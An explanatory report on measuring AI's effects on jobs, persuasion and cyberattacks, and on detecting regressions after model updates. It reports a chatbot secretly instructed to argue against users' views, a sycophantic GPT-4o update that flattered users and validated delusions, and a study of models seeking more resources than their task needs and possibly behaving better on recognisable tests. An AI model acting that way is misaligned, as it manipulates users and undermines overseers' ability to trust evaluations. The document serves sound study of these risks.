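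The estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that without AI the adopters would have lost two juniors, like the other firms, and ended up with 48. Nobody can observe that number, but researchers can compare how junior staffing changed in both groups in earlier years. If the adopters also lost two more juniors than the other firms between 2022 and 2024, about half of the estimated effect probably came from a trend that began before the tool arrived.

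The method also assumes that one group's use of AI doesn't affect the other group. Suppose the other firms lost two juniors because the adopters lowered their prices and took their clients. If neither group would have shrunk without AI, the real loss is six jobs at an adopter plus two at a competitor, but the formula still gives four. If the competitors had instead hired the juniors whom the adopters turned away, the formula would overstate the loss.

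Random assignment solves the first problem but not the second. Imagine that an AI tool helps half of all applicants write better applications for 100 jobs. Those applicants get 60 of the jobs and the control group gets 40. The experiment shows a large benefit from the tool, although there are still only 100 jobs.

Control groups also disappear as adoption spreads. Chen and Stratton studied 718 firms that adopted coding tools at different times, which let them compare early adopters with firms that had not yet adopted. Once every firm has the tool, researchers can compare heavy users with light ones, but those firms are likely to differ in other ways.

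### The ARIA pilot

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to connect tests of a model with observations of people using it. Its programme is called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, or ARIA. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets out three levels of testing for the same application:

- **Model testing** uses a fixed set of prompts to confirm that the application can do what its developer claims.
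- **Red teaming** has people try to make it fail.
- **Field testing** has people use it in a more ordinary way and then fill in a questionnaire.

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot to which five organisations submitted seven applications. The pilot used three scenarios, each a harmless stand-in for a more serious problem. In TV Spoilers, an application had to discuss a series without giving away the plot, much as another system might have to protect private or dangerous information. Meal Planner tested whether it respected dietary needs, as a stand-in for risks of personalisation such as harmful bias. Pathfinder tested its travel advice for confident falsehoods. An application could also break the rules by withholding information it was allowed to give, so refusing everything was not a safe strategy.

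NIST (2025) combined annotators' judgements and testers' questionnaire answers into scores from 0 to 10, with higher scores indicating more risk. It published three examples:

| Application and scenario | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

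NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another, because each had a different task. The differences within each row are more interesting. Application C looked riskiest on the fixed prompts and least risky in field testing, when people used it normally, and the reverse was true of B. The fixed meal prompts were unusual (one asked for Fourth of July hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better"), so they may have caused problems that ordinary users rarely met. Even this comparison is rough, since the field score includes users' opinions and the model-testing score doesn't. Users rated C as less risky than the annotators did, and B as more risky.

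The annotators' judgements were also uncertain. Across the pilot's 508 annotated dialogues, they initially found a broken rule in 29 percent of the judgements that gave a clear yes or no. In a smaller set that NIST calls calibrated, the figure was 18 percent (49 of 267). The dialogues include those in which red teamers were trying to break the rules, so neither figure is a failure rate for ordinary use. Dividing the 508 dialogues among seven applications and three levels of testing leaves about 24 per combination on average, or fewer for applications that took part in several scenarios.

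ARIA's field testing is closer to real use than a benchmark, but it measures how people interact with an application rather than effects on society. The testing had no comparison group planning meals without the application. Participants reported how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip, but no one checked whether they did. NIST has said the programme may later expand to broader effects, such as those on the workforce.

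### Work: finished projects and actual jobs

The Remote Labor Index is a benchmark of freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. Evaluators give the projects to AI agents and count how often the result is at least as good as the human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded 2.5 percent of the time. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

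That is an enormous improvement in 13 months, but it doesn't mean that AI has taken 41.3 percent of freelance work. A client who doesn't know in advance which projects will succeed has to check every one and pay a person to redo the failures. Suppose a project costs $100 when a person does it, and that an AI attempt plus the checking costs $15. The average cost of trying AI first is then:

$15 + (1 − success rate) × $100

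At a success rate of 2.5 percent, this comes to $112.50, so trying AI wastes money. At 41.3 percent, it is $73.70. At about 21 percent, the rate in Anthropic's table for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, it is $94, a saving many clients would consider too small to matter. On these assumptions, a model's score can rise from 2 to 14 percent without giving anyone a reason to change how they work, while a rise of a few more points can matter. The effect on jobs would then follow a very different curve from benchmark scores.

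Productivity gains also tend to shrink outside the laboratory. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the evidence up to September 2025. Gains ranged from 20 to 60 percent in controlled trials and from 15 to 30 percent in field experiments, and were generally lower in natural experiments, where researchers study a change they didn't arrange. The review suggests that firms have trouble fitting AI into their existing work. The choice of tasks may also contribute, since more than 70 percent of the experimental studies used simple, well-defined tasks.

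The employment results are more mixed. In online freelance markets, the closest match to the Remote Labor Index, demand for replaceable skills such as writing and translation fell by 20 to 50 percent, while demand for AI-related work rose. The review reports that US companies that adopted AI cut hiring of junior employees aged 22 to 25 by 13 percent, and that effects in Denmark were smaller than 1 percent.

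Part of such a disagreement can come from averaging. If young workers make up 5 percent of a workforce and their employment falls by 13 percent, total employment falls by only 0.65 percent. But this can't fully explain the Danish result, because del Rio-Chanona and colleagues say that demand for novices didn't fall there either. Danish firms may have used AI differently, or something else may have reduced junior hiring in the US at the same time. That second possibility is hard to exclude with a difference-in-differences study if the firms that adopted AI were also the ones that had overhired a few years earlier.

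A percentage cut in hiring also reduces employment by a much smaller percentage, at least initially. For example, a firm with 100 juniors might normally lose 30 and hire 30 each year. If it hires 13 percent fewer, it takes on 26 and has 96 juniors after a year, a 4 percent drop. The firm has laid no one off, so a count of layoffs would miss the four young people it didn't hire.

Firms and their customers can adapt in ways that reverse the effect. If AI lets each worker produce 25 percent more and the firm lowers its prices, employment depends on how much more customers buy:

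change in employment = (1 + growth in sales) / 1.25 − 1

If each worker at a firm produces 25 percent more, the firm needs 12 percent fewer workers when sales grow by 10 percent, but 12 percent more when sales grow by 40 percent. A trial that accurately measures productivity therefore can't predict the number of jobs. Workers also adapt by moving to other occupations, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that new kinds of task can offset some of the job losses.

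All the employment studies in the review came out before the Remote Labor Index existed, when even the best agents would have failed nearly all of its projects. The small Danish effect is therefore good evidence about the first years of chatbots but weak evidence about agents that can finish two in five of those projects. The Census figure doesn't provide better evidence about these agents, because a business can count as using AI even if its staff only use a chatbot to edit emails.

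### Persuasion: one open conversation and eight weeks of hints

Research on persuasion has the clearest comparison between a controlled test and ordinary use. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 text conversations. People rated their agreement with a policy, talked with a person or a model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters who had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. AI still shifted opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did on a 100-point scale.

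AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come from the amount of information it provides. AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, professional canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person, and AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

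In these experiments, every participant agreed to a conversation and the persuader stayed on the subject. Velez and colleagues tested persuasion without either condition. They built a working chatbot, recruited 3,160 registered voters in three US states and let them get used to it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. The others used an unmodified version. At the end, some of this second group had a single open conversation in which a chatbot argued against their view.

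The open conversation moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 21 percentage points in the intended direction (95 percent interval: 16.9 to 24.9). Eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point (95 percent interval: −1.6 to 3.7). On a more sensitive three-question measure, the effect of the covert argument was just large enough to distinguish from zero.

The earlier paper *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. The covert chatbot did poorly at both. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the participants assigned to it had seen a mention, so the researchers added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even with these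 changes, 40 percent never saw a mention.

Their figures make it possible to estimate how much each step contributed. On the three-question measure, the open conversation had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary) and the covert campaign had an effect of 0.034. Being assigned to the covert chatbot raised the share of people who received at least one argument for the intended side by 51 percentage points. If the campaign affected only people who received an argument, its effect on them was:

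0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

Limited reach accounts for a factor of about two. The remaining factor of about five, from 0.07 to 0.36, concerns what happened to people who received the message.

Length probably explains some of that. Covert conversations contained a median of 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. Timing also matters, because researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while a covert mention could have been weeks old by the final survey. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after 5 to 10 months and found that AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. A 21-point shift measured within minutes is therefore a poor estimate of how people would vote months later.

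The covert result also has limits. Velez and colleagues chose a subject on which few people have firm views and paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, which should have made persuasion easier. But they used only a short, restrained instruction. A company could train a model specifically to persuade, and its users wouldn't know that they were in a study.

Covert persuasion can matter as well as open persuasion, because a campaign's total effect depends on how many people it reaches. If 1 percent of voters agree to an open conversation that moves them by 21 points, average support rises by 0.21 points. A covert campaign that moves every user of a popular chatbot by 1 point could have a larger effect. If 5 percent of voters agree to talk, the two effects are about equal. A benchmark of persuasiveness doesn't measure how many people would agree to talk. For example, Chen,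 Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found in survey experiments with 19,145 people that models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, but an advertisement can reach people who would never discuss politics with a chatbot.

Users can also react against persuasion. People with the covert chatbot were more likely to call it biased and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Their use didn't fall detectably during the study, but the weekly payments gave them a reason to stay. If a company pushed harder, its chatbot might persuade each user more but have fewer users.

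Rival campaigns would also adapt. If both sides use equally persuasive models on the same voters, the shifts in votes may largely cancel. Voters could still come to believe more false things, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. A study that measured only votes would miss this harm.

### Cyberattacks: counting reports and assigning blame

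The AI Security Institute's network test showed that the best models can break into a simulated company without human help. Evidence on real attacks comes from agencies and victims, and it changed quickly in autumn 2026. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported much the same on 3 November. Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

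These statements may be less contradictory than they look. It takes time for victims to discover an attack and for investigators to work out how it happened, so a rise that began in September could easily have gone unnoticed until November. The statements also concern different things. AI-assisted attacks can increase while the total barely changes, if attackers who used to work by hand switch to AI.

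Japan has counts of certain personal data leaks because companies there have to report them. The Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026) lists reports of leaks through unauthorised access.

| 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Leaks affecting over 1 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 |
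| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 22 |

The daily rate rose fivefold from September to October. The previous fiscal year had 1,256 reports in total, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). Greater willingness to report might explain some of the increase in small cases, but it is harder to believe that companies had previously kept quiet about leaks affecting millions of people, so something besides reporting almost certainly changed.

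Still, the 830 reports may cover fewer than 830 attacks. The commission notes that when a company outsources its data handling, the company and the contractor may both report the same event. A single attack can also affect many companies. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes an attack on 13 November on KARTE, a service run by the company Plaid, that caused data breaches at about 2,200 companies. If each of them filed a report, this attack alone would produce more reports than the 2,094 the commission received from April to mid-October. The commission's figures are also provisional, and they leave out sectors such as finance and telecommunications, whose reports go through other government bodies. The total of 260 million people affected, about twice Japan's population, counts many people more than once.

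The commission's table has no column for AI. Japan's National Cybersecurity Office thought attackers may have used AI to research targets and break in, according to ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026). *Double Trouble* (2026), an article on the news site Nippon.com, went further, describing many of the attacks as powered by AI tools.

Reports grew by about 9 percent a month from April to August. By a crude estimate, continued growth at that rate would have produced roughly 144 reports in the first 16 days of October, so about 690 were above the trend. It would be wrong to attribute all 690 to AI, because a newly discovered flaw in popular software or an attack on one large contractor could cause a similar jump. But some of the 144 expected reports may also have involved AI, since attackers were already using it before October.

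Evidence that an attacker used AI also doesn't show whether the attack would have happened without it. The British centre said that AI had changed the speed, scale, persistence and cost of attacks, but that the weaknesses being exploited were not new and the tools gave typical attackers no new capability. An attacker who could always have broken into a particular company may now have time to break into fifty. In that case AI accounts for most of the additional victims, even though a skilled person could have carried out any one of the attacks without it. This seems the most plausible reading of the British evidence, but the Japanese counts can't confirm it without investigations of individual cases.

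Researchers could compare these reports with reports of leaks that AI does little to cause, such as those from lost laptops. If both kinds rose together, companies had probably become more willing to report. If only break-ins rose, greater willingness to report would be a much weaker explanation, although the comparison still couldn't separate AI from other causes of hacking.

Attackers and defenders also respond to each other, so even accurate counts are hard to interpret. The head of the British centre said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux project had fixed more than a thousand in a month. If defenders find the flaws first, the number of attacks may stay flat while models become much more dangerous. A colleague at the centre warned that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, so this balance may not last.

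Attackers can then move to targets where one successful attack affects many victims. In a survey, the Japanese firm MM Research Institute counted 52 breaches in November at providers of cloud services for businesses, compared with fewer than 10 a month until the summer. If that shift continues, the number of attacks could fall while the number of people affected rises.

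## Detecting what gets worse when a model is updated

Evidence about effects on society often takes months to collect, and the model may have changed by the time the evidence is available. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. Any such update can improve some behaviours while making a previously acceptable one worse, which software engineers call a regression. New instructions, settings or servers can also cause regressions, even when the model itself stays the same.

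Statisticians use "regression" differently, to mean either fitting a line to data or regression to the mean, in which a more ordinary result tends to follow an extreme one. Regression to the mean can look like damage from an update. If a developer makes twenty trial versions of a model and releases the one with the highest test score, that version is probably good, but luck probably also raised its score. The score will therefore tend to fall on the next test even if nobody changes the model.

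A change in what people ask can also look like a regression. Suppose a model answers 95 percent of simple questions and 70 percent of hard ones correctly. If 80 percent of users' questions are simple, it gets 90 percent right overall. If people come to trust it and ask harder questions, so that only 60 percent are simple, the figure falls to 85 percent with no change in the model. Testing the old and new versions on the same questions avoids this problem.

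### How an average hides lost answers

Suppose a developer gives the same 1,000 questions to the old and new versions of a model, and the score rises from 80 to 82 percent. The marks for individual questions might look like this:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 740 | 60 |
| Old version wrong | 80 | 120 |

On the 1,000 test questions, the new version gained 80 correct answers and lost 60 of the old version's 800. An answer that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong is called a negative flip. The negative flip rate here is 60 out of 1,000, or 6 percent. For someone who already relies on the model, the more relevant figure may be the share of previously correct answers that are now wrong, which is 60 out of 800, or 7.5 percent. A clinic that had checked 50 standard questions and found every answer correct could expect about four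 of those answers to be wrong after the update.

The 2-point gain may not be real either. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results like these, ignores the 860 questions whose marks didn't change. If the two versions were equally good, each of the other 140 would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, so the developer should expect about 70 of each. The test measures how far the actual counts are from an even split:

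(gains − losses)² / (gains + losses) = (80 − 60)² / (80 + 60) ≈ 2.86

The conventional threshold is 3.84, which two equally good versions would exceed about 5 percent of the time. They would produce a result of 2.86 or more about 9 percent of the time (p ≈ 0.09), so this test doesn't establish that the new version is better. With 25 gains and 5 losses, the score would also have risen from 80 to 82 percent, but the result would have been 13.3, strong evidence of an improvement. The two average scores therefore aren't enough to judge an update.

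McNemar's test measures only the net change, so it can also miss serious damage. If 60 gains had offset the 60 losses, the result would have been zero. To find such losses, the developer has to check which kinds of questions got worse. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 questions were about medicine doses, and the new version lost 30 of those and gained 5. That group's result would be (5 − 30)² / 35 ≈ 17.9, which is very unlikely to be due to chance, even though the overall score went up. But checking many groups creates false alarms. With 20 groups and the usual threshold, about one will look significantly different by chance.

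### Running the same version twice

The update may not have caused all of the 60 lost answers, because the model might answer differently if asked the same question again. If a model has probability q of answering a question correctly, the chance that it is right the first time and wrong the second is q × (1 − q). This is zero for a question it always gets right and 25 percent for one it gets right half the time. If 180 of the 1,000 questions are of the second kind, running the same version twice will produce about 45 apparent losses and 45 apparent gains.

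Developers can measure this noise by running the old version twice with the same questions and settings. If the old version's second run gets about 45 questions wrong that its first run got right, a loss of 60 after the update is much less alarming. McNemar's test already accounts for this noise when used to assess the net change, but the negative flip rate doesn't, so a flip rate reported without this control is hard to interpret.

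To identify which questions got worse, the developer has to ask both versions each question several times. A question that the old version got right ten times out of ten and the new version got wrong ten times out of ten is almost certainly a real loss. If both versions had a 50 percent chance of getting it right, this pattern would occur about once in a million trials.

### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

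The best-known early study of such changes, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT, on eight tasks. The most striking result was on a test of whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, where GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 percent while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 percent.

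The June version of GPT-4 called about 99 percent of the numbers in the test composite (divisible by something other than 1 and themselves). Half were composite and half were prime, so it scored close to 50 percent. It would have scored about 2 percent on the 500 primes alone and nearly 100 percent on the composites. The score therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 had become much worse at mathematics. The first version of the study, posted that July, had used only primes. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that a test can't distinguish a loss of skill from a change in which answer the model usually gives if every question has the same correct answer.

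GPT-4's response to an instruction to think step by step had clearly changed. In March it typically worked through the problem in about 640 characters, and in June it gave a bare answer of about 4 characters. Without that instruction, its accuracy fell about 9 points, from 59.6 percent in March to 51.0 percent in June, compared with 33 points when the instruction was included. So most of the decline came from ignoring the instruction. That was a regression for anyone whose prompts relied on it, but it was different from the loss of mathematical ability that readers might infer from the headline figure.

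Critics had a similar objection to the programming test, which required code to run directly and pass its tests. Chen and colleagues found more formatting mistakes from both models in June. Someone who copies code out of a chat window may never notice extra formatting marks around it, but those marks may break a company's product if its software sends the model's reply directly to another program. Chen and colleagues and their critics both had a point, because the same change can be a regression for one user and harmless to another.

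The study also measured how often the two versions gave different answers to the same question. On a task of counting numbers with a certain property, 67.6 percent of GPT-4's answers changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that the study's figures for how often a single version gave a different answer when asked again were 2.8 and 7.0 percent. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain most of the change. But another project, ChatLog, tracked ChatGPT's performance on some common benchmarks and found that most shifts were below 5 percent.

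### An instrument for measuring drift

Kaplan's own study, published in October 2026, is about "disposition drift", Kaplan's term for changes in a model's tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting human oversight. One set of 30 questions, each worded in six ways, tests self-interest, meaning whether a model seeks more resources, access or influence than its task needs. A second model classifies each reply as aligned or not.

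To test the instrument on changes of known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models, that is, trained them further on a narrow set of examples. The main one was Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers. The examples were 6,000 medical questions with answers, and Kaplan varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all.

Before looking for drift, Kaplan ran every version of the models twice. Two runs of the same version typically differed by about 3 percentage points, with little tendency in either direction. Kaplan also calculated the smallest drift that the instrument would detect 80 percent of the time, which is 2.8 times the standard error of the comparison. This was about 3 points for a model that gave aligned answers about 95 percent of the time, and between 6.5 and 11 points for models that answered less consistently. Halving any of these figures would take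 four times as many questions.

A short safety test can miss substantial declines. Kaplan's set of harmful requests had only 35 questions and could not reliably detect drifts smaller than 11 to 23 points. Even after fine-tuning on entirely correct medical advice, Qwen refused 79 percent of the harmful requests, down from 87 percent, but the test had too few questions to establish whether that drop was real.

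The next table shows what happened as Kaplan increased the share of harmful answers in Qwen's training. The self-interest columns show how much the percentage of aligned answers changed compared with the version trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | Self-interest, reasoning on | Self-interest, reasoning off | Harmful medical advice, reasoning on | Harmful medical advice, reasoning off |
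|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 7% | 54% |

When three-quarters of its training answers were harmful, the model still looked unchanged as long as it reasoned first. With reasoning off, it gave harmful answers to 42 percent of new medical questions. A developer who tested only the default setting, with reasoning on, would have passed this model, and it would have been dangerous for a customer who later turned reasoning off to save money. Kaplan recommends testing safety in both modes.

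Combining everything into one score can also hide drift. In a preliminary run with seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score did not change, although some of the seven did. The same run suggested a drop of about 18 points in self-interest, so Kaplan chose that behaviour for further study and wrote new questions, which gave an estimated drop of 12 points. Some shrinkage was likely because of regression to the mean, since Kaplan had picked self-interest partly for its large initial result.

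The study's main weakness is that Kaplan caused the drift deliberately, in two small models. It shows that the method can detect a known change, but not how often commercial updates cause drift. The questions were also recognisable as tests. Kaplan found no sign that this affected the results, but a model that behaves better on recognisable tests could pass any evaluation of this kind.

### One name, two behaviours

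Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found a large change in the behaviour of a commercial model whose name stayed the same. They tested it in 20-turn conversations in which another model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas. Graders looked for harmful behaviours, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and for helpful ones, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help.

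The researchers compared tests of ChatGPT-5 from August and October 2025. Both used the model name "gpt-5-chat-latest" in OpenAI's API, which lets other software send requests to a model. Harmful behaviours outweighed helpful ones by roughly ten to one in August, but by October helpful behaviours outweighed harmful ones by a similar ratio. ChatGPT-4o's results were about the same in both months, which makes it less likely that a change in the simulated user or the grading caused the reversal. Each comparison covered only 14 conversations, but a reversal this large is hard to attribute to chance.

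This change improved the model, but a hospital or regulator that relied on the August result in October would still have been wrong about it, and the next unannounced change could make the model worse. OpenAI can point a name ending in "latest" to a new version at any time, so two tests under that name may not be of the same model.

Kirgis and colleagues also found that API results could be a poor guide to the product people use. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat window. For ChatGPT-5 the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction, so a developer couldn't correct API results by a fixed amount.

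In the chat window, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often on average, but the averages hid a difference in timing. ChatGPT-4o suggested it most often around the fourth turn and then less and less, while ChatGPT-5 suggested it more often as the conversation went on. For someone whose delusion is getting worse, a suggestion near the end may matter more than one near the beginning.

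### The over-flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o describes a regression that more questions in the existing tests would not have revealed. The company began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered people, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that it supported even delusions and destructive ideas. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

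Before release, the update had generally done well on OpenAI's standard test sets, including those for behaviour. Safety tests concentrated on malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. A small group of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares two versions on different users, and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided that the users' positive response outweighed the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

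The A/B tests were weaker evidence than they seemed. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and the A/B tests relied partly on the same kind of rating. A model trained to win approval tends to do well on a test of approval. OpenAI thinks that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the part of the training that had limited sycophancy.

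OpenAI detected the problem quickly. It monitored early use over the weekend and by Sunday was sure something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The company then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said it would block a release over behaviour problems, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even small updates. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

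### Faults around Claude in 2025 and 2026

The problems with Claude in August and September 2025 were harder to find because they affected only some requests. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces them to the systems that run the model.

The first fault began on 5 August, when 0.8 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine change on 29 August made this much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 percent of requests. Two more faults appeared on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or caused obvious errors in code. The other sometimes excluded the most likely next token from selection.

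Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic had trouble distinguishing their complaints from the usual ones. When it opened an investigation in late August, some users were having serious problems while others noticed nothing, so the reports seemed to contradict one another. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. Anthropic fixed the faults on most of its services between 2 and 16 September. It announced on 12 September that it had found the causes and declared the incident over on 17 September, according to its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025).

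Anthropic had relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and releases to small groups of users. The evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The first fault was also too rare for an ordinary test to catch. If Anthropic had sent 1,000 benchmark questions through the same system as its customers' requests, about eight would have gone to the wrong servers. Even if this had turned four right answers into wrong ones, the score would have fallen by only 0.4 points, well within a margin of error of about 2.5 points. Under the same assumptions, the score would have fallen by 8 points in the worst hour, which would have been easy to see.

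A fault that affects few requests can still reach many people. About 30 percent of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. If each request independently had a 0.8 percent chance of going to the wrong server, a user would have a 30 percent chance of being affected at least once after about 45 requests. The actual rate varied, and a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so the damage was concentrated on particular people. An average over all requests would also hide this concentration.

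The token-selection fault could make the same prompt succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Running the same version twice can help reveal such faults. If a model normally changes 5 percent of its answers between runs and the figure rises to 8 percent, something may be wrong even if the average score has barely moved.

Afterwards, Anthropic developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that customers use. It also added a check for unexpected characters and began building better tools for investigating users' reports.

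A similar episode followed in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the product around the model:

- On 4 March, the company lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because the tool sometimes thought for so long that it appeared frozen. Users found it less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
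- On 26 March, it released a change meant to delete the model's old reasoning once, when someone returned after an hour away. A bug deleted it again on every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful and repeated itself. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between actions to 25. This made the code worse, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

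Anthropic made the first change deliberately. Internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits, and the company wrongly expected users to prefer the shorter waits. The deletion bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The length limit passed several weeks of testing with no regression in the evaluations the company ran. When Anthropic later ran a broader set, one evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

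A drop of that size is easy to miss. If it was 3 percentage points and 14 percent of answers flip between versions, as in the earlier example, a developer would need about 1,200 questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Detecting a 1-point drop with the same probability would take about 11,000.

These changes didn't affect the API, so an outside researcher who tested the same models through it would have found nothing wrong. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, noted that the complaints were about real problems, though the models themselves had not caused them. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, to test the effect of each line, and to release risky changes gradually.

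Anthropic also said that more of its staff would use the exact version the public gets, because some had been using a different one for testing new features. OpenAI made a similar change when it investigated complaints about its programming tool, Codex. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* says the company moved all internal use to its customers' setup, added a command for sending feedback and ran extra evaluations on different combinations of hardware.

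The time between introducing each problem and beginning to remove it varied widely:

| Problem | Introduced | Fix or reversal began | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-flattering GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | 27 April 2025 | 3 |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 30 |
| Stray characters in Claude's answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 | 8 |
| Claude's likeliest token dropped | 26 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 9 |
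| Lower reasoning effort in Claude Code | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 |
| Claude Code's reasoning deleted | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 |
| Length limit in Claude Code | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 |

Most of the 34 days for reasoning effort were not spent on detection, because Anthropic knew what it had changed and first tried to make the setting easier to find. Of the others, the fault that initially affected fewer than 1 percent of requests took the longest to fix. All seven cases come from companies that chose to publish an account, so they can't show how long a typical regression lasts or how many nobody finds.

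### A routine for tracking changes

There is little good evidence about which monitoring methods work. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool. Only nine evaluated it on a live system, and 45 contained no formal evaluation. For generative AI, much of the evidence consists of vendors' claims. The following routine is therefore based mainly on the statistics and the published failures.

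Evaluators first need a fixed version of the model to compare against. Where possible, they should test a dated version that the developer has promised not to change, and record the standing instructions, reasoning setting and tools. They should run the same tests on the live product. If only the live product gets worse, the cause is probably a newer model or something in the product around it. If both get worse on the same day, evaluators should suspect the servers or their own scoring. They should also save every answer, because developers eventually retire old versions. If evaluators later switch to a better automatic judge, they can rescore the old answers with it, so that a change of judge doesn't look like a change in the model.

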